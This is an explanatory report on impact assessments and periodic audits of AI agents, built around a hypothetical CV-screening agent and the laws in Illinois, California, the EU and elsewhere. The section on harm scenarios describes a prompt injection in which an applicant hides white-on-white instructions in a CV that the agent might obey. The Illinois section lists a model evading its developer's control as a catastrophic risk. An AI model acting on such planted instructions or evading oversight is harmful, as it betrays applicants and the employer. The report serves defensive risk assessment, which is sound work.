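# Periodic audits and risk impact assessments for AI agents

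## What AI agents, audits and impact assessments are

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal by using software tools, with limited human approval along the way. Organisations use agents to answer customers, write code, process invoices and screen job applicants. Regulators want impact assessments and audits to be used to oversee these systems. An impact assessment is a documented prediction of whom an agent could harm, how badly and with what likelihood, and it sets conditions on the agent's use. An audit is an evidence-based check of an agent or an organisation against stated criteria, ending in a reported conclusion. A periodic audit repeats the check at intervals to find out whether the conditions on use are still being met.

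Both instruments are older than AI agents. People devised them for things that change slowly, such as a planned dam or a year's accounts.

### What makes a system an agent

The term "AI agent" has no settled definition. The OECD's *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* compares the features that existing definitions cite most often, and the EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems in general, does not define "agent". *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a system that breaks a goal into smaller tasks, orders them, and works through them without asking a person to approve each step. It calls outside tools, such as a database, a calendar or an email account, and changes things outside itself, for instance by sending an email, editing a record or paying an invoice. It also checks the results and adjusts the plan, perhaps by retrying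 or by passing the case to a person. The paper treats tool use as the critical difference between an agent and a language model on its own.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter test for its inventory of 30 widely used agents. It includes only products that can reliably make at least three tool calls on their own, have write access to a computer, can work from a general goal without step-by-step instructions, and can adapt to new tasks. It also excludes agents built for a single domain, so a specialised hiring product would not appear, although 11 of the 30 agents are advertised as automating business functions such as HR and sales.

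Many earlier disputes about algorithmic harm involved classifiers such as COMPAS, a tool in the US criminal justice system that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. A court official reads the score and decides what to do, so any harm passes through that person, who can disregard the score. By contrast, many of an agent's outputs take effect at once. Staufer and colleagues distinguish agents from chatbots in a similar way, because a chatbot often causes harm when a user acts on its answer, while an agent can cause harm directly.

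An auditor can learn a good deal about a classifier from a table of inputs and scores. For an agent, the order of events also matters, including what happened after a tool returned an error. The action log records what an agent was asked, what it read, which tools it called and what followed.

Autonomy comes in degrees. Staufer and colleagues use a five-level scale that describes the user's role, from an operator who directs the work to an observer who only watches. In their index, several agents for business workflows reach the upper three levels once they are in operation, because a new email or a changed database entry triggers them and nobody takes part in the task itself. The autonomy limit is the chosen line between actions an agent may take alone and actions that need a person's approval. Breeze, an agent builder from the software company HubSpot, requires approval by default, but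 the customer can configure an agent to act without it.

### A hiring agent

A hypothetical employer receives 30,000 job applications a year and uses an AI agent to process them. The agent reads the CVs, ranks the candidates, books interviews in the recruiters' calendars and sends rejections, and no one approves any of these steps. A vendor built the agent on a language model that another company trained. The agent also stores recruiters' feedback, such as a note that a candidate was too junior, and uses it in later rankings.

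Agents much like this one are already in use. In their survey of common agent types, Nannini and colleagues describe a recruitment agent that screens and ranks CVs, schedules interviews, drafts rejection emails and connects to applicant-tracking software such as Workday or Greenhouse. EU law classes such a system as high-risk. The illustrative agent differs only in that it sends the rejections instead of leaving drafts that a recruiter can read, so the candidate may be the first person to see them.

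### Who can change the agent

The hiring agent involves three organisations. The model developer trains the underlying AI model. The agent provider, here the vendor, builds the agent on that model and supplies it. The deployer, here the employer, uses the agent. The legal terms are similar. Under the AI Act's definitions, which the European Commission publishes online as *Article 3*, the vendor is a "provider" and the employer is a "deployer" because it uses the system under its own authority. An employer that develops an agent and puts it into service for its own use is both a provider and a deployer. Nannini and colleagues stress that the model and the agent are legally separate, and that different companies may be responsible for each.

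Each of the three can alter what happens to an applicant.

- The model developer can update or withdraw the model. An update may affect every agent that runs on it, and the developer need not know that this employer exists.
- The vendor can rewrite the agent's standing instructions, switch to another model, add or remove tools, and redesign the memory.
- The employer can change the job requirements, connect new databases and move the autonomy limit. Its recruiters also change the contents of the memory whenever they give feedback, and they may not think of this as modifying software at all.

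None of them sees the whole system. Staufer and colleagues give HubSpot's Breeze as an example. HubSpot's software automatically selects one of OpenAI's models, and the customer fills in fields in a prepared prompt. HubSpot cannot anticipate every use, and the customer cannot inspect how the underlying model behaves. OpenAI is in a better position with its own ChatGPT Agent, because it controls both the model and the software around it and can see how the agent is deployed. Few companies are in that position. Nearly all the agents in the index run on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families, and nine of the 30 explicitly let the customer choose among model suppliers. Even OpenAI has limited control over what happens when its agent interacts with outside tools.

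Staufer and colleagues note that dependence on a few models has one advantage for oversight, because evaluators can concentrate on those models. But they also warn regulators and buyers that documents covering only the model can give false assurance, because an agent's conduct depends on its tools and its degree of autonomy. For the hiring agent, a thorough safety report on the model would not show whether the vendor's instructions or the recruiters' feedback skew the ranking.

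### Assessment, audit and neighbouring terms

People use "assessment", "evaluation" and "audit" loosely. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "assessment" as the umbrella term. In its vocabulary, evaluation measures or analyses a property of a system or an organisation, verification confirms whether a particular claim is true, and an audit is a systematic kind of assessment that can involve both. An impact assessment is a narrower kind of assessment, a forecast of the probability and severity of harm. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the same two factors.

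| Activity | Who does it | When | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Usually the deployer, with information from the agent provider | Before use, and again after important changes | A prediction of harms, with conditions on use |
| Evaluation | Anyone with enough access: developer, provider, deployer or outside researcher | At any time, most often before release | A measurement, such as an error rate |
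| Audit | An internal team or an outside auditor | At intervals, or after a significant event | A conclusion on whether stated criteria hold |
| Monitoring | Mainly the provider and the deployer | Continuously or frequently during use | A running record, with warnings |
| Conformity assessment | The provider, in some cases with an outside body | Before the system enters the EU market | A demonstration that a high-risk system meets the AI Act's requirements |

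In the hiring case, the employer might predict in its impact assessment that the agent will reject capable people with career gaps, and might therefore require a recruiter to review a sample of those rejections every week. An evaluation would run the agent on test CVs and count the errors. Monitoring would track the weekly rejection rate. An audit would establish whether recruiters carried out the reviews and whether the agent treated those applicants as the employer said it would.

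Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, define an audit as systematic, independent and evidence-based, yet they also describe internal audits by a company's own staff. They report that outsiders do not regard internal audits as credible, partly because companies seldom publish the results. It seems best to treat independence as a matter of degree and to assess it for each audit.

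Researchers also disagree about where monitoring ends and auditing begins. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, published by the US standards institute NIST, count any measurement of a system in operation as monitoring, whether or not it is continuous. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, propose turning auditing itself into continuous statistical monitoring that estimates the risk that a system breaks a constraint. The technical case for this is good, since a system in use produces new evidence every day. But someone would still have to interpret the estimates and sign the conclusion, which is the part of an audit that outsiders rely on.

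Conformity assessment is the most specific of these terms, and readers may mistake it for an outside audit. For most of the high-risk uses that the AI Act lists, including employment, the European Commission's *Article 43* requires the provider to use internal control, without a notified body (an outside assessor that a member state designates). The vendor of the hiring agent therefore assesses its own product. Verma and colleagues include employment among the fields in which notified bodies evaluate systems, which does not match the article's text.

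### Auditing procedures and auditing behaviour

An auditor can examine an organisation's procedures or a system's behaviour. At the employer, an auditor of procedures would check who may change the agent's instructions, whether anyone handles complaints, and whether staff follow the written rules. An auditor of behaviour would examine what the agent does with actual or test applications. An organisation can do well in one audit and badly in the other. For example, an employer with excellent paperwork may have an agent that rejects suitable applicants. An agent may also perform well on the day of the test even though anyone in the HR department can change its instructions the next day.

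Brundage and colleagues argue for auditing the organisation as a whole. They use the term "abstraction error" for the mistake of drawing conclusions about an entire system or company from one component. They argue that risk comes from digital systems, hardware and governance together, so even a rigorous test of a model cannot settle every safety claim. Their argument concerns the developers of the most capable models and explicitly excludes companies that only deploy other people's systems. The reasoning also applies quite well to an employer, though an employer has far less to show an auditor than a model developer does.

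In the same paper, Brundage and colleagues hold that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model. An employer that deploys an agent cannot arrange the model audit. It can buy an audit of its own procedures and of the agent's behaviour in its own setting. Beyond that, it depends on what the vendor and the model developer have allowed others to examine.

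### Where the two instruments came from

Impact assessment came to AI from environmental policy. US federal agencies have had to write environmental impact statements for major projects since the National Environmental Policy Act took effect in 1970. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, April 2018), from the AI Now Institute, a research centre then at New York University, was an early full proposal to apply the idea to automated decisions by public agencies. Route Fifty's *Assessing the impact of algorithms* (2018) reported the reasoning behind the analogy. An environmental statement makes an agency more sensitive to environmental values and informs the public about what is planned, and an algorithmic one could do the same for software. The proposed process began with a review before the agency acquired a system, followed by disclosure, a period for public comment,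 a period for legal challenge and, finally, renewal of the assessment.

Governments and companies adopted parts of this process. According to *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments*, Canada soon required its agencies to complete a checklist version, while Facebook and Google commissioned human rights impact assessments of their platforms and products. A checklist is much less thorough than a process with public comment, but both now go by the same name.

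AI audits are modeled on financial audits. Verma and colleagues quote the accounting scholar Michael Power, who called auditing "an active process of making things auditable". Checking a company's accounts requires ledgers, accounting rules and a profession that people trust to apply them. AI has much less of this. Verma and colleagues find that standard tools and metrics are missing and that developers often treat documentation as optional.

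The conclusions of an algorithm audit can depend heavily on its criteria. In 2016, in one of the best-known early audits, the US news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a tool that gave each defendant a single score, which outsiders could compare with later events. ProPublica found that the tool wrongly flagged Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white defendants. The developer replied that the scores were calibrated, meaning that a given score corresponded to about the same rate of reoffending in both groups. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that analysts can reach conflicting conclusions from the same data when nobody has fixed the standard of fairness beforehand.

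### A description of one moment

An impact assessment or audit describes an agent as it was when someone examined it, with a particular model, instructions and memory. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading in some respects "within days or weeks", because developers adjust models and the surrounding software, and users change their habits. Behavioural drift is any change in an agent's behaviour after its assessment, intended or not.

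Rao and colleagues observe that an AI system may respond differently to the same input. If an auditor gets two different results from the hiring agent, the agent might therefore have changed, or its responses might only vary between runs. Rao and colleagues also observe that controlled tests before release cannot reproduce the conditions of real use.

The AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change after market entry that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or its intended purpose. A new model version might qualify, but it is much less clear whether several hundred small pieces of recruiter feedback would. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose drift nobody can trace cannot at present meet the Act's essential requirements. Their reading of the law is strict, and it puts the burden on the provider to show what has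 changed.

One remedy is to also require a new audit or assessment after certain events, called triggers, such as a model update or an incident, without waiting for the next scheduled one. A trigger works only if somebody notices the event. Suppose an auditor examines the hiring agent in January and finds its rejections sound. In early February, recruiters' feedback begins to shift the agent's ranking towards graduates of a few universities, but no one at the employer or the vendor notices. If the next audit is the following January, the agent will have handled about 27,500 applications since the change began.

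## Which laws require audits or assessments of agents

The main US and European laws apply to an AI agent through the duties they place on the company that trains its model or on the organisation's use of the agent. They do not treat agents as a separate category. In the hiring example, Illinois may require an annual audit of the model developer, and California may require a risk assessment from the employer.

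### Illinois's annual audit of developers

In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of companies that develop AI models. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) concerns "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used in any later fine-tuning.

The heaviest duties fall on a "large frontier developer", a company that trains such a model and, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. From 1 January 2028, it must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a set of procedures for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which the developer considers a model dangerous, the security of unreleased models, the response to incidents, and the risks of using models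 inside the company.

Annual audits start on the same date, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. An independent third party must report whether the company has substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls in detail. The company then publishes a redacted copy of the report. If it fails to have the audit done, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for a later violation. The first penalty is at most 0.2% of the minimum revenue at which the law applies, so publicity may matter more than the fine.

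The definition of catastrophic risk narrows the audit a good deal. It covers only the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The model must also have done one of the following:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act such as theft or extortion, without meaningful human oversight;
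- evaded the control of its developer or user.

Acting without meaningful human oversight is close to the usual description of an agent, so the legislature clearly had autonomous conduct in mind. But an agent that wrongly rejects several thousand job applicants falls far below the threshold.

### What the Illinois auditor checks

Law firms have published conflicting summaries of the Act. Cooley says it takes effect on 1 January 2028, but the statute's final section gives 1 January 2027. Wilson Sonsini correctly says the requirements start in two waves, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* also says the audit requirement phases in a year after the law takes effect. A developer that relied on Cooley's date could miss a year of duties, because from January 2027 it must file a disclosure statement with the state, protect whistleblowers and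 report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

The summaries also differ on what the auditor examines. Cooley describes an audit of compliance with the whole Act. Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois legislature passes landmark AI safety bill*, published before the governor signed the bill, describes a check against the developer's own safety framework and says some industry groups objected to it. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) says the audit covers the law's section on frameworks.

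The statutory text supports DLA Piper's reading. The auditor checks compliance with "the requirements of this Section", which is Section 10. Besides the framework, that section requires transparency reports on new models and regular summaries of the risks from internal use, and it forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The duties to report incidents, file the disclosure statement and protect whistleblowers are in other sections, so the auditor does not have to check them.

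### Other states and Congress

Illinois took most of its Act from California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the definitions and thresholds closely track those two laws, and the audit is one of the features that Illinois added. Latham & Watkins find no equivalent of the audit in either state's law. An earlier version of the RAISE Act contained an audit clause, but legislators dropped it.

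California started by regulating AI auditors. *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws in September 2026. The first gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for "independent verification organizations", which are auditors whose expertise in assessing AI risks the agency has recognised (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The second applies to everyone who sells AI audits. It requires the agency to open a registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and, from that date, bars anyone unregistered from offering, selling or conducting an audit of the kind the law covers, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

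California's SB 813 sets requirements for auditors, which Fox-Sowell calls "new audit requirements". The bill expressly does not require anyone who develops, deploys or operates an AI system to undergo an audit, and the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote it, calls the framework voluntary. A company might still buy an audit because, if someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a recognised standard is relevant evidence, though it does not decide the case.

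SB 813 is also broader than the Illinois Act in one respect. It defines an audit as a check of the internal controls that an AI system or model needs to comply with state law, with no minimum for computing power or revenue. That definition could cover an audit of an employer's hiring agent.

Two other efforts are at an earlier stage. DLA Piper reports that Virginia's SB 384 directs state officials to study the feasibility and effects of a system of independent verification organisations. DLA Piper also describes a discussion draft in Congress, the "Great American AI Act", which would have the federal government license such organisations and require large developers to retain them. MLex (2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, was among the sponsors of bipartisan legislation introduced in July. No federal audit requirement had become law by early December.

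A federal law could displace much of the Illinois scheme. Section 17 of the Illinois Act allows a developer to comply by meeting an equivalent federal standard, if that standard includes independent audits. The drafting is slightly inconsistent, because the federal audits would have to cover the reporting of critical safety incidents, while Illinois's own audit clause does not cover the section that requires those reports.

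The first audits under the Illinois Act are due in 2028, and California's registry may not open until 2029. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex that "2027 is going to be the year of the AI audit", but this seems more likely to be true of legislation than of audits.

### The White House Accord

The earliest dates come from a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, but later reports list SpaceX instead of xAI. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution"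 crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the terms more critically as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The accord had no dates until December, when the companies and the administration agreed on them (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

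Stan points out that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The order of the other deadlines is also awkward, because each company is to hire its auditor a month before its minimum standards are due, and an audit needs criteria to check against. The auditor could spend that month advising on the standards, but it would then be auditing rules it had helped write.

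### High-risk uses in the European Union

The EU's AI Act also has duties for model developers, but its main assessment requirements depend on what a system is for. They cover listed high-risk uses, including recruitment, credit scoring and access to public benefits, and AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. An amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed the high-risk requirements until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for the regulated products.

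The provider has most of the obligations. It must manage risks throughout the system's life, prepare technical documentation, build in logging and human oversight, carry out the conformity assessment and keep monitoring the system after sale. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it operates and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. It must also inform people when it uses a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them.

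Only some deployers must also complete a fundamental rights impact assessment, a prediction of how using a system could affect people's rights. Article 27 requires one from public bodies and from private organisations that provide public services, for nearly all the listed uses. The requirement also covers any organisation that uses AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. A city council would therefore need an assessment before first using the hiring agent, but a private retailer using the same agent would not, even though applicants have as much to lose in either case.

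The Act requires periodic outside audits, but this requirement seldom applies to agents. A notified body that has approved a provider's quality management system under Annex VII must audit that system periodically. Providers of recruitment systems use internal control instead, so these audits don't apply to them.

### Whether the AI Act fits agents

Experts disagree about whether these rules suit agents. Critics argue that they fit badly because the Act relies on an intended purpose, which the provider specifies before sale, and a general office agent has no single purpose. An employer that uses such an agent to screen CVs may turn an ordinary system into a high-risk one without noticing. Under Article 25, the employer may then count as the provider and take on the provider's duties.

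The supply chain is another difficulty. Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its tools and components, except some that are free and open-source. This works for parts the provider chose in advance, but it is hard to apply to an agent that finds and calls an outside service while it is working. Behavioural drift also makes compliance harder, and Nannini and colleagues think it rules out compliance when nobody can trace it.

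The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the Act's existing rules apply to agents because its definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model cover them, even though agents are not a separate category. An agent that interacts with people or generates content has been subject to transparency rules since 2 August 2026, and one with a high-risk use will have to meet the high-risk requirements as well. The Commission adds that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive when it designates the model as posing systemic risk, which gives the developer further risk management duties. The Act's definition of an AI system also supports the Commission's reading, because it mentions varying levels of autonomy and possible adaptation after deployment.

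The Commission is surely right that the Act covers agents, and a vendor would be unwise to argue that its hiring agent falls outside it. The critics make a better point when they question whether anyone can carry out the duties, which a definition cannot settle. The Commission describes its regulatory considerations on agents as "only preliminary". It has also invited tenders for technical work on evaluating the safety and security of agents, which suggests that it still considers the matter open.

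### Privacy and automated-decision laws

Some duties to assess an agent's impact come from laws that predate agents. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, requires a data protection impact assessment when an organisation systematically evaluates people by automated means and bases significant decisions on the result. Its recitals give online recruitment without human intervention as an example. The employer in the hiring case therefore needs a GDPR assessment now, regardless of the AI Act's timetable. It also needs a legal basis for letting the agent reject people on its own, because the GDPR restricts such decisions.

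California has similar rules under its consumer privacy law, and they protect job applicants as well as customers. A covered business must do its own assessment of the privacy risks before it uses automated technology to replace, or substantially replace, human judgement in a significant decision such as hiring. For processing that began before 2026 and continues, the deadline is 31 December 2027. The business must review each assessment at least every three years, and sooner after a material change.

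Colorado has moved away from impact assessments. Its AI Act of 2024 would have required deployers of high-risk systems to complete one every year, and again after a substantial modification. The legislature postponed that law and in 2026 replaced it with a narrower one, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new law relies on notices, explanations of adverse decisions and an opportunity for human review. These measures may help an applicant who already suspects that something went wrong, but they do much less to make an employer check thousands of applications for a pattern that no single applicant can see.

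According to Cooley, a Vietnamese law requires high-risk AI systems to undergo conformity assessment, audits and independent testing before deployment and again after significant changes.

### Guidance written for agents

Most documents that deal with agents by name are guidance. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. It recommends that organisations assess an agent's risks beforehand, restrict the tools and data it can reach, decide when a person must approve its actions, and keep monitoring and testing it in use. This is close to what an impact assessment of an agent should contain, including a limit on its autonomy. But the framework is voluntary, and organisations do not have to show an auditor that they followed it.

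In the UK, the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, published a report on agentic AI in the same month. According to the report, organisations are responsible for data protection in the agents they develop or use. The UK's version of the GDPR also requires organisations to assess high-risk processing. In March 2026, the Competition and Markets Authority published consumer law guidance for businesses whose agents deal with customers. Both documents apply existing law to agents, and neither creates a duty to have an agent audited.

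### What the new US audits leave out

The new US audit commitments, in Illinois and under the White House Accord, concern model developers. In Illinois, developers also write much of the standard they are audited against. The law lists the topics a framework must cover but lets the developer decide how much risk is acceptable, so a company with lax thresholds could follow them faithfully and receive a clean report. Outsiders can still read and criticise the framework, and the company must publish a justification within 30 days of any material change to it.

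Cooley sees the Illinois Act as a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work as intended. This improves on self-reporting, but the processes are those of the company that trained the model, so an auditor could do everything the Act requires without examining any agent in use at a customer's business. The vendor of the hiring agent has no duties under the Act if it only builds on another company's model. The employer has none either, because the Act uses "deploy" to mean making a model available to others.

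Auditing developers first has some merit, because an employer cannot arrange the model audit that Brundage and colleagues consider necessary. One audit of a large developer could also serve thousands of its customers. It is uncertain how much those customers will learn, and DLA Piper considers it an open question whether the published reports will affect vendors and customers at all. A report on how a developer guards against biological weapons will do little to help an employer decide whether to trust a ranking of CVs.

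The EU and California base their requirements on how a system is used, which is where an applicant would be harmed, but the provider or deployer generally carries out the assessment itself. Among the laws discussed here, Vietnam's comes closest to an outside check on the system in actual use. New York City's hiring law, in force since 2023, also requires an annual bias audit of automated hiring tools. For most agents in the US and the EU, an outside audit of their conduct is optional for the deployer.

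### The duties that apply to the hiring agent

Suppose the employer is a private company that recruits in the EU, California and Colorado, and earns enough revenue to fall under California's privacy law. Suppose also that the model behind the agent comes from a large developer that signed the White House Accord. New York City's law would also require a bias audit for jobs there.

| Duty | Duty-holder | Date |
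|---|---|---|
| Hire an external auditor under the White House Accord (voluntary) | Model developer | By 31 December 2026 |
| Annual independent audit under Section 10 of the Illinois Act | Model developer | From 1 January 2028 |
| Conformity assessment and later monitoring under the EU AI Act | Vendor, as provider | From 2 December 2027 |
| Human oversight, monitoring and log-keeping under the EU AI Act | Employer, as deployer | From 2 December 2027 |
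| Fundamental rights impact assessment under the EU AI Act | Not this employer, unless it provides public services | From 2 December 2027 |
| Data protection impact assessment under the GDPR | Employer | Already in force, before processing begins |
| Privacy risk assessment in California | Employer | Before use, or by 31 December 2027 if processing began before 2026 |
| Notice, explanation and human review in Colorado | Employer | From 1 January 2027 |

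The December 2027 dates may be later for this agent. The AI Act generally exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the requirements begin to apply, until their design changes significantly. A vendor that sells the agent before then could claim this exemption. Vendors and regulators will probably argue early on about whether a new underlying model or a rebuilt memory counts as a significant change. In the meantime, the employer has to get the GDPR and California assessments right.

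## Assessing an agent's impact before deployment

The steps of an impact assessment are much the same whether the law requires it or an employer chooses to do it. The employer decides what counts as the system, lists what the agent can do and chooses which actions need approval. It then describes how people could be harmed, rates each harm, adds safeguards and records who accepts the remaining risk.

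A standard data protection assessment may be too narrow for this. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) sets out a broader method for researchers who apply for EU funding, as advice with no official status. Rijo (2026) reports in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* that Mantelero argues people who carry out data protection assessments pay little attention to other rights in practice. A team concerned with consent and storage periods could easily miss the hiring agent's most obvious harm, which is unfair treatment.

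### Drawing the boundary

The employer should ask whether it needs an agent before describing one. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) lists "zero questions" for this, including whether existing methods would solve the problem better and how much risk the AI would add to them. HUDERIA is a voluntary method for assessing AI, and the Council of Europe is a human rights organisation separate from the EU. In the hiring case, the alternative is recruiters who read 30,000 applications a year and also reject good candidates. The employer needs a rough estimate of their error rate to compare with the agent's.

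The employer next decides which components count as part of the system. A vendor may sell the hiring agent as one product even though it contains several agents, perhaps one that ranks candidates, one that manages calendars and one that writes emails. If the employer assesses only the ranking agent, it will miss anything the email agent passes on. A workable rule is to include every component that can change what happens to an applicant, whoever owns it.

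Under that rule, the underlying model is part of the system, even though the employer cannot examine it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) explains why a user may not know about risks that arise further up the supply chain. Suppliers may keep what they know confidential, or may not realise that they have created a risk. Some risks appear only when components from different suppliers interact in use. The employer should therefore record what it asked the vendor and which questions the vendor could not answer.

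### The action inventory and the autonomy limit

Nannini and colleagues describe the basic compliance task for an agent's provider as a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. A deployer needs the same list for its own installation. In *The FRIA is coming*, Kumar observes that governance teams can usually describe the model, the vendor and the intended use, but are much less certain what the system can reach once someone has connected it to company data. Kumar argues that these access permissions often matter more than the model's design.

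A short inventory for the hiring agent might look like this, with the vendor's default limits in the last column.

| Action | What the agent reads | What it changes | Who is affected | Default limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank candidates | CVs, job requirements, memory | Order of candidates in the applicant-tracking software | All applicants | Acts alone |
| Book an interview | Applicants' emails, recruiters' calendars | Calendars | Shortlisted applicants, recruiters | Acts alone |
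| Send a rejection | The ranking | The applicant's inbox and the status of the application | Rejected applicants | Acts alone |
| Store a note | Recruiters' feedback and any other text it handles | Memory, and so later rankings | Future applicants | Acts alone |

The employer might well forget the last row, because storing a note doesn't feel like an action. The inventory should also list everything the agent's accounts permit, which is often more than its job requires. If the email connection opens the whole recruitment mailbox, the agent can read ten years of correspondence, including letters from referees who were not applicants themselves.

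Once the list is complete, the employer sets the autonomy limit for each action, based mainly on how hard a mistake would be to undo and whether anyone would notice it. A double-booked interview can be put right with an apology, and the people involved find out at once. A wrongly rejected applicant usually can't tell that there was an error, and by the time anyone discovers it, the job has gone to someone else. Rejections are therefore the obvious candidate for human approval.

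But approval takes time. Suppose the agent rejects 27,000 of the 30,000 applicants. Checking those rejections at two minutes each would take 900 hours a year, about half of one person's working time. At 20 seconds each it would take 150 hours, but that is too little time to judge a CV. Reed and colleagues see a clear risk that people in this position stop exercising judgement and rubber-stamp what the AI suggests. The Council of Europe calls the result an "illusory" sense of human oversight. An autonomy limit should therefore include enough staff time for reviewers to judge each application.

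It is safer for the email software to block any rejection that a recruiter hasn't approved than for the vendor to instruct the model to ask first. A model can misinterpret an instruction or stop following it during a long task. More generally, Nannini and colleagues recommend enforcing an agent's permissions outside the generative model.

### Writing harm scenarios

A harm scenario describes a group of people, a sequence of events and a consequence. For example, "The agent rejects applicants with a career gap after ranking them below equally qualified applicants without one" is specific enough to rate and later test, unlike "The agent may be biased."

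Most assessment templates are organised by right or by type of harm, which helps to check that nothing is missing. But an agent can cause harm through a chain of actions that are each harmless. Reading an applicant's email is harmless, and so is sending one, but an agent that can do both can send one applicant's details to another. The inventory is a practical way to find such chains. The hiring agent has five sources of information (CVs, job requirements, memory, applicants' emails and calendars) and four outlets (the ranking, calendars, outgoing email and memory). A small team could go through all 20 pairs in an afternoon, asking what would happen if the wrong information passed from the source to the outlet.

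Some of those sources contain text written by strangers. An applicant could hide an instruction in a CV as white text on a white background, which the agent would read but a recruiter would not see. Language models do not reliably separate the material they are processing from the instructions they should follow, so the agent might act on it. Anyone can attempt this, because a recruitment inbox accepts documents from everyone.

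Tools connected later are harder to assess because they are not in the inventory. A recruiter might add a web search tool to check employment dates, and the agent might then find applicants' social media accounts and consider those too. The Council of Europe warns that modular designs and open interfaces make it easier to repurpose a system, and advises updating or repeating the assessment when that happens. The simplest safeguard is to require that each new tool be added to the inventory and assessed before anyone connects it.

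Reed and colleagues note that an agent may also delegate work to other AI systems, some of which may be untrustworthy. If the hiring agent sends foreign-language CVs to a translation agent at another company, that company holds the applicants' data, and any translation errors affect the ranking. The employer can prohibit delegation, or allow it only to named agents that have their own rows in the inventory.

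### How the main templates rate harm

The Council of Europe uses four variables, which are common in human rights work. Scale is how serious the harm is, and scope is how many people it affects and for how long. Reversibility is how far those people can return to their earlier position, and probability is how likely the harm is.

Scope also includes the share of a particular group that is exposed. Suppose the agent misreads CVs in a layout that many blind applicants use. It might wrongly reject only 40 people a year, but they could be nearly all of the employer's blind applicants.

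The main templates differ more in how they combine such judgements than in what they cover.

| Template | Intended users | What it covers | How it rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment | Federal departments, for which it is mandatory | Project, system, algorithm, decision, impact, data and mitigation | Points, converted into four impact levels |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Any organisation | Affected parties, benefits and harms, failures, foreseeable misuse and measures in response | No compulsory scale, because it is guidance |
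| HUDERIA | Public bodies and companies | Context, affected people, 17 areas of concern and mitigation | Four variables, which users combine as they choose |
| EU fundamental rights template (draft) | Deployers covered by Article 27 of the AI Act | Use, affected people, risks, oversight and response to harm | Article 27 sets no scale |

Canada's questionnaire is the most mechanical. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. Earning at least 80% of the mitigation points reduces a project's risk score by 15%. The final percentage places the project in one of four levels, which determines the safeguards the department must adopt.

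Suppose a project scores 130 risk points, or 77% of the maximum, which puts it at Level IV, the highest. With 62 mitigation points, its score falls to 110.5, or 65%, and it drops to Level III, but with 61 it gets no reduction and stays at Level IV. Because a single point determines the whole reduction, departments close to the threshold have an odd incentive.

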